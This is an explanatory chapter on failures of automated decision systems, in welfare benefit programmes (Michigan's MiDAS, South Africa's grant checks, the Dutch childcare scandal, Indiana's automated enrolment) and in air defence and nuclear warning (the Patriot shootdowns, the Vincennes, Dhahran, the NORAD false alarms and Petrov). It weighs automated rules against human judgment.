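People often quote an error rate of 93 per cent for MiDAS, a figure that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported when the state published it. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed 22,427 of these and found no fraud in 20,965. The 93 per cent therefore applies to fewer than half of the flagged cases and may not hold for the other 31,206.

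A later review covered 62,784 cases. The computer had started 22,589 of these and then referred them to an investigator. The State of Michigan reports that reviewers reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings in this group. Involving an investigator may well have prevented some false accusations. But the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap between 93 and 44 per cent.

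A reversed finding of fraud also doesn't always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The state said that in most of the later reversals, people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anybody. In others, the wages in the employer's quarterly report hadn't been earned in the weeks for which the person claimed benefit. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it owed a refund in only 13 per cent of the reversed cases, partly because it had often collected none of the penalty. By then it had paid back $722,093.

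The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and other accounts are less favourable. Bridge Michigan reports that the system flagged 40,000 people with valid claims, which is hard to reconcile with the state's explanation. In both accounts, the system wrongly accused a very large number of people of fraud.

Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives a similar figure of 92 per cent, but this is the share of appealed fraud findings that the state's auditor found were not upheld. As with Australia's aged-care reviews, appeals aren't a fair sample of all decisions. Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016, so the agency often lost even after it had stopped automatic fraud findings, though MiDAS did far worse. The auditor also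 found that the agency had failed to notify people properly in 2014, so some learned of the accusation too late to appeal.

In 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed in a legal settlement to make its new practices binding, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### Automated refusals in South Africa

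An automatic refusal can be harder to notice than a debt, because the agency just doesn't pay. South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant during the covid-19 pandemic for people with little or no income. By early 2025 it paid 370 rand a month. The country's social security agency reported in October 2024 that more than 17 million people had applied and 8.5 million received the grant, according to Daily Maverick's *High court declares SRD grant regulations unconstitutional* (2025). Many of the others may not have qualified, so we can't tell from these figures how many people were wrongly refused.

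People could apply only online, and the agency then automatically checked their bank accounts and government databases, such as those for unemployment insurance and student aid. An applicant qualified only if her income that month was 624 rand or less. As with Ana Keller's loan repayment, a single deposit of 700 rand could therefore disqualify her for that month's grant. The same could happen if a database still listed her in a job she had lost the year before.

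The result of an automated check was often final in practice, although in principle it is only evidence, and the applicant could explain the deposit or show that the database is out of date. Daily Maverick describes people waiting for approval every month, with little means to appeal if the agency excluded them.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and the Pretoria High Court (2025) ruled in their favour on 23 January 2025. Judge Leonard Twala held that the online-only application, the income limit and the value of the grant were unconstitutional. He also ordered the government to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, as allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold* reports.

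The judge accepted that the state may protect a grant from abuse. But according to the Institute for Economic Justice, he found that the bank checks and inaccurate databases were not reasonable safeguards and that the government had designed them to limit the number of eligible people who got the grant. When a system is meant to control spending, the agency has less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments, because the refusals save it money. It may not learn of them unless people can complain.

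In March 2025 Twala gave the government permission to appeal the ruling to the Supreme Court of Appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*.

### A harsh rule and a risk model in the Netherlands

A harsh legal rule caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which people often blame on an algorithm. The state paid parents an advance towards their childcare costs, and parents had to pay the rest themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority could reclaim the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and fallen 200 euros short of her share could have to repay all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

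The authority also used a learned model that gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. This discriminated against foreign parents, who were more likely to have to produce their paperwork. Separately from the model, the authority investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to parents who used those agencies.

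The model affected who had to prove their claim, and the legal rule determined what happened if they couldn't. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent with a missing receipt could still have lost everything. A law that required her to repay only 200 euros would have ruined far fewer families, though the selection would still have been discriminatory.

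### Measuring the effect in Indiana

All these cases are well known because something went badly wrong. Benefits systems that pay the right amount on time don't prompt public inquiries, so failures are over-represented in the public record. The inquiries explain in detail how particular systems failed, but they don't show how often automated decisions are wrong in general, or whether officials would have done better.

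Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, measured how automation affected the number of people receiving benefits. In 2006 Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to automate the help caseworkers gave claimants, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Claimants now dealt with a website and a call centre instead of a local caseworker. Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* lists the resulting problems: IBM's process had a zero-tolerance policy for errors, people had to submit all their eligibility documents again, and they waited a long time on the telephone.

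IBM processed applications for two-thirds of Indiana's counties, while the others kept the old arrangement. Wu and Meyer could therefore use the other counties to estimate what would have happened without automation. Comparing enrolment before and after the change would have been misleading, because it coincided with a deep recession, when more people needed help. If, for example, enrolment rose by 20 per cent in the ordinary counties but by only 2 per cent in the automated ones, it would be 15 per cent lower in the automated counties than it would have been without automation (102 people instead of 120 for every 100 enrolled before), even though it had risen everywhere.

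In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer used linked records on nearly 3 million recipients and found that one year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15 per cent in food assistance, 24 per cent in cash assistance for poor families and 4 per cent in Medicaid. They attribute most of the difference between the programmes to recertification, when recipients have to prove again that they still qualify. Under a zero-tolerance policy, recipients can lose a benefit over a missing document each time they recertify. Enrolment fell more in poorer counties and in those that IBM took over earlier.

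The effect depended on whether people were already receiving benefits. Automation tended to remove needier people among existing recipients but deter less needy people among new applicants. This is perhaps because people who badly need the money will persist with a difficult application but may later lack the time, phone credit or stable address to keep proving that they qualify. An average across both groups would have hidden this difference, and could have suggested that the extra paperwork had little effect on how well the programmes reached the poorest people, even though many of them had lost their benefits.

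Indiana is not a typical example of automation either. The state later abandoned IBM's system, and Wu and Meyer chose Indiana as a case in which automation had gone wrong. The study can't separate the effects of the software from those of the call centres, the demands for documents or the loss of local caseworkers, and it doesn't establish how many people who lost benefits were legally entitled to them. But unlike the inquiries into Robodebt and MiDAS, it estimates what would have happened without the new system.

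Wu and Meyer found that much of the decline in Medicaid enrollment persisted after Indiana disbanded its automated system.

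## What happened when air defence systems identified targets by rule?

Air defence systems treat an aircraft's failure to answer a radio signal as evidence that it is hostile, much as Robodebt treated an unanswered letter as evidence of a debt. Partly for this reason, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, although the crew were flying home at the speed and height their instructions prescribed.

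### From a radar echo to a target

A radar sends out pulses and receives the echoes. A computer joins successive echoes from one object into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction. Rules then assign the track to a class, such as aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile, and the operators choose which classes the system should engage.

The rules also use identification friend or foe (IFF). A ground station or ship sends a coded signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies. In Iraq, coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken. The British Nationality Act program had the same problem when information about an abandoned baby's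 parents was missing.

The real criteria are secret, but an invented example is a rule that classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is fast, is descending towards the radar and doesn't answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so a battery that detects one has to assume the missile is aimed at it.

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, level 5 on the scale of automation, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, level 6, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, complained mainly that automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

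An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace crowded with friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning that they couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left operators too little time to control each step, and by 2003 automatic operation was normal.

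### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry into the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

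The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. A rule that covers every such missile makes sense for a system the Army may send anywhere, but friendly aircraft are also more likely to match it.

The Tornado's IFF almost certainly had a fault. The ground crew had tested the encrypted mode before take-off and the navigator had checked the switches, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any signal during the flight. The board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for returning without IFF, but the airmen could follow them only if they knew it had failed.

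The battery's crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. With a fuller picture of the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The battery had also not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a complete power failure in the Tornado would presumably have stopped its transponder from replying in either mode.

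The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have seemed reckless. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

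The published summary doesn't specify which mode the system was in. A human may well have been in the loop, since the crew decided to engage before launching the missile. They had a minute to decide, based on a symbol and an unanswered interrogation, and they followed their self-defence rules. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

### The F/A-18

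After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. Hawley writes that batteries kept their computers in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. At battalion headquarters, the officer in charge of the engagement wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries under his command were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what he intended. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

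There was no ballistic missile. The interceptor's own radar seeker switched on near the predicted meeting point and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. Hawley has never believed the crew knew they were firing at an aircraft.

Hawley's account is more specific than the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, which says only that the system classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. If he is right, better rules for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved this pilot, because the track didn't come from the pilot's aircraft. The commanders' safeguard also failed. They had added a human step without changing what the software would do once somebody took that step.

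An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, and it seems to have done this well. The Defense Science Board reports that it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) relays a more sceptical view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that none of the nine was a Scud, the type Patriot had struggled against in 1991, and that the system couldn't cope with Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The board accepted that the ballistic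 missiles were relatively slow, but thought their short range made them fairly demanding targets.

During the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If Patriot's rules had wrongly classified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false targets alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of the targets classified as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. The real risk was harder to calculate, because about 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

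Trusting nearly every alarm was dangerous in Iraq because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, though a crew would be right to do so in a heavy missile attack. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy attacks. It also found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

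The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that the Army relied too much on the software, but doubts that an operator watching it can reliably correct its mistakes. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After 1991 the Army had cut crews' training and staffed batteries with less experienced people, apparently assuming that more automation required less skill. Training consisted largely of drills, so the crews, like the rules, coped badly with situations nobody had planned for. In Hawley's view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

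Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in concluding that the shootings were predictable. But the British board independently criticised the same training, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes occurred in later tests of Patriot software when events did not go as planned. The Army added false-alarm cases to its courses and began to teach crews how to question a classification, but it did not make the courses substantially longer.

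### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers, displays and weapons, tracked the Airbus and supplied information. But Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and the missiles launched only after he had turned a key.

The ship's computers recorded the flight second by second. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares those recordings with what the crew remembered. The airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Several crew members recalled it descending, and some put it at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired.

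The airliner's flight lasted about seven minutes. It took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had thrown books and loose equipment onto the floor of the control room. An operator classed the airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

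Soon afterwards another operator announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. He had seen an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was transmitting only an ordinary civilian code, and the main Aegis system recorded no other. The operator was using a separate device aimed at the Bandar Abbas area, which he had to adjust by hand to follow a moving aircraft. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

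Rogers learned of the approaching aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The Vincennes broadcast warnings, but the airliner didn't answer. One officer said that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers held his fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles, the distance at which he had planned to shoot. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, two men had identified the track as a routine airliner, but the officer responsible for that ship's weapons didn't recall hearing them.

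When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending. His own console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked his own screen, but he trusted his colleagues and passed on the report. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

Investigators never satisfactorily explained the mistake. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that doesn't fit. The ship's recordings also suggest that the crew may have mixed up track numbers, which could explain some of the false readings but probably not all of them. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131. When an operator called up 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit, his console displayed a different aircraft 110 miles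 away, flying at 448 knots. The crew afterwards reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although it never exceeded about 385.

### Blaming the crew or the machine

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the 1988 investigation into the Vincennes, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the first leaks from the investigation in roughly the same way, with the people wrong and the machine right. Patriot could be read as the opposite case, in which the machine was wrong and the people were right.

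But those data were awkward to use. Although the system measured the aircraft's height accurately, the ship's large displays showed only its course and speed. The stressed crew had to get its current height from a small readout on a console or pass it on by word of mouth. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding an indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

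Rogers's superiors also disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal" and censured the officer who had passed it on. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because even without the F-14 report Rogers would have had to treat an "unidentified, assumed hostile" aircraft the same way. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he conceded that the crew had made mistakes but denied that they were critical or negligent. All of these men were judging their own side, and Crowe put most of the responsibility on Iran.

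If Crowe was right, labelling the airliner an assumed enemy mattered more than the misreading. It had received that label by default, and its pilots could clear it only by answering the radio or turning away. The warnings called it an "Iranian fighter" or an "unidentified aircraft", and the U.S. Department of Defense found that such messages didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft. The ship's crew therefore had little practice with challenges to innocent flights, even though at least 1,775 airliners crossed the area in a single week that July.

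An automatic version of Aegis might well have fired too. Suppose its rule had been to fire on any unidentified aircraft that came within ten miles and ignored repeated warnings. The Airbus would have met every condition even though it was climbing. A rule that also required the aircraft to be descending would have protected the Airbus, but might have let through an attacker who stayed high. The computer's accurate height reading could have saved the passengers only if a person or a rule had given it enough weight.

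In the Patriot cases, too, people had made the decisive choices long before the crews began their shifts. They had approved broad criteria, deployed a battery without its communications equipment and taught its crew to trust what the screen showed. Replacing the operators or correcting one line of code would not have changed those choices.

### A third of a second at Dhahran

The opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real target, killed more Americans than the two Patriot shootings of 2003. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. It also wounded 97 people, and no Patriots were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, traced the failure to a tiny error in how the battery's computer converted time.

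When the radar first detected an object that might be a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The system then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the program had to convert the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits for the number. Cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every count. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, and

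3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate moved from its proper place:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate was too far off for the system to track a Scud, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

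The designers had built Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and they expected batteries to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place. An error of a few metres would hardly have mattered under those conditions. In Saudi Arabia, batteries stayed in place for weeks and faced targets more than twice as fast.

The Army learned about the drift on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when Israeli crews who had recorded their systems' performance reported that the gate had moved by 20 per cent after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to time, so Army officials could have calculated that it would reach the critical 50 per cent after 20 hours, but they didn't. They assumed that other crews weren't running their systems continuously for even eight hours. They did write a software correction, and on 21 February they warned users about "very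 long run times" without specifying how long that was.

Restarting the system reset its clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. A crew who knew about the 20-hour limit could have protected the barracks this way. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud struck.

Even a more alert operator would have had little information to act on that night, because the faulty calculation kept the real target off the screen. Operators can override a false target because they can see it. American commanders had also decided not to use data recorders like the Israeli ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

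### When people are too slow

Automatic fire is easiest to justify when there is almost no time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes into view three kilometres from a ship will hit it in ten seconds. If an operator needs four seconds to understand a warning and three to approve a shot, the gun has only three seconds to shoot the missile down. Navies therefore use close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire at missiles by themselves.

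A crew can still decide when to allow automatic fire. On the day of the shooting, one of the Vincennes's two close-in guns was out of order. The other was in automatic mode but had a "hold fire" order in place, so it couldn't shoot on its own.

Such guns have a mixed record. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode and never fired. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both airmen survived. After the attack on the Stark, the US Navy reminded its captains that they needn't wait for an attacker to shoot first, and this influenced what happened on the Vincennes.

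Rocket defence has an advantage over ordinary air defence because an unguided rocket follows a predictable path and carries no passengers. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground. If no aircraft is nearby, a false alarm usually just wastes an expensive interceptor. Rockets can also arrive by the dozen, and operators who insist on checking every target could be overwhelmed. Hawley, who criticises Patriot, accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against such mass attacks. He considers automatic fire justified when the threat requires it and trained crews know when to distrust the system.

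Interception records need careful reading. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long public dispute over how Patriot performed in 1991. In June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use, and the Pentagon later said that air defences had stopped all but one. That is a good result against fast targets, but the count doesn't show how many shots the crews approved individually, or how the rules would have performed with thousands of friendly aircraft overhead.

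Keeping people in control can also make air defence too slow. After the F/A-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively disabled the batteries, since a ballistic missile often arrives before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction was never tested.

The argument from speed is weaker for a single drone. A crew who detect one five kilometres away, flying towards them at 180 kilometres an hour, have 100 seconds before it arrives, which is more than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado. If 50 drones arrive together, the same crew have only two seconds for each. Some of the drones overhead may also be their own, and a small friendly drone without a transponder would send no identifying signal, just as the Tornado sent none.

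## What part have automatic rules played in nuclear warning and launch?

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. That is far longer than the minute the Patriot crew had to respond to the Tornado, but it has to be enough for officers at several command posts and a president who may be asleep. In the American system, software processes the warnings, and only the president can order a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system that could pass on launch orders even after its leaders were dead.

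### From a satellite to the president

After a series of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how it worked. Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compared it with the heat patterns of earlier Soviet launches. Some minutes later, ground radars were expected to pick up the missile itself. The designers wanted two kinds of sensor because something that fooled a heat detector, such as a natural event in the atmosphere, probably wouldn't fool a radar.

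Most of the data went to NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, whose command post was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD analysed it and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all these posts, so officers could check NORAD's results.

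If a detection might be a threat, the duty officers at the four posts hold a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thinks the threat may be real, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joins only at the next stage, a missile attack conference, and by October 1980 nobody had ever called one. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, about one every four days, and none of the threats was an attack.

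This system is advisory for nuclear weapons, because they are launched only if the president orders it. At lower levels, though, officers followed rules that left them little choice. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to send bomber crews to their aircraft on any indication of an attack. A low threshold makes sense for that step because bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape, and a false alarm does little harm, since the crews can switch off their engines and stand down.

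### Launching before the missiles land

Ballistic missiles cannot be recalled, yet the United States has had plans since the late 1970s for "launch on warning", which means firing its land-based missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warhead arrives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, although the Strategic Air Command used that term for a slightly later launch, after confirmation of the attack. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces the long argument over the policy.

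The case for launching on warning is that an enemy knows where the missile silos are, so many of the missiles may be destroyed if the president waits for explosions to confirm an attack. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a prompt launch would make attacking the silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union.

But the policy leaves very little time for judgment. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers would need some of that time to evaluate the warning and find the president. A 1975 RAND report estimated that American missiles would need about seven minutes from the president's decision to reach high altitude. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the president would have three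 to seven minutes to decide.

A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves even less time to respond. In October 1979, a radar picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and produced a false warning of such a missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, at four in the morning. Odom later wondered how anyone should use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

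Odom opposed making launch under attack part of the war plan. He thought the warning systems weren't good enough to confirm that an attack was under way, and he pointed out that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Paul Nitze, a veteran official with hawkish views, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The Reagan administration would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it wanted Soviet planners to remain uncertain about what it would do. George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama criticised the high-alert posture, but neither changed it in office.

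Much less is known about Soviet policy. Soviet early warning systems were at first too poor for launch on warning, but this became more plausible by the early 1980s. Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia plans to launch on warning.

### Test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a simulated attack that had somehow entered the live display during computer testing. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

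In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on to Brzezinski the explanation that Brown had written for the president. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. The system was designed for this comparison, which is why it had direct lines from the sensors. According to Brown, a threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

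Brown was reassuring a president about the department he himself ran, and his account is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive posting, which reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Luck may also have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that officers were sceptical from the start because tension between the two countries was low, which no procedure can guarantee.

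After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but hadn't received the money. After the false alarm, it got a separate $16 million test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

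### A 46-cent chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so NORAD couldn't see what it was sending to SAC. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that SAC's screen later showed 2,020 land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

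Officers at all the posts realised within minutes that the data were false. They checked the satellites and radars, as the design again called for, and found that these had detected nothing. They also saw that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one post to another. Noticing this took judgment, and Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could cover every such situation. Hart and Goldwater also wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

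A rule caused one last confusion. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling such a conference also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

Three days later the fault recurred. A program meant to catch it didn't work, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Budura (1980) records in *3/6 June False Indications* that SAC would now wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for data directly from the sensors. NORAD also stopped sending its test messages in the format of an attack warning.

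Brzezinski's call may have come during the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, writes that Brzezinski was told of 250 missiles, then 2,200, and was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Brzezinski's phone rang at three in the morning, which fits the June alarm because it began at about 2:26.

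Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the computer's error. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that officials blamed a chip or a tape instead of the way they had designed the system, and that a false alarm could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. That March, Soviet submarines had fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the early track of one was consistent with a target in North America. If the chip had failed that night, the sensors would have been detecting real missiles during the false alarm.

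A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use would not have prevented either American alarm, because a human already had the final decision in both, and the errors affected the information that person would have received.

### Five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension at the time, when the United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that since 1981 the KGB had made it a "main objective" not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

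The satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. Petrov told TIME in 2015 that the system gave the warning "the highest degree of certainty". He still judged it a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

His main reason was that he had learned to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles could not cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the more reliable ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Even so, he thought the chances that the attack was real were about even.

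Little of this reasoning was part of Petrov's orders. Arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), said that every protocol required him to report the launches up the chain of command. The radar check may have been closer to official procedure, since Russia's mission to the United Nations has said that retaliation requires confirmation from several sources, according to the Wikipedia article *Stanislav Petrov*.

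If so, Petrov's superiors might also have waited for the radars. His job was to pass on or reject a warning, and he had no authority to launch, so we can't know whether he prevented a war. Much of the story rests on interviews he gave many years later. But he did keep a false report from reaching frightened leaders who would have had only minutes to consider it.

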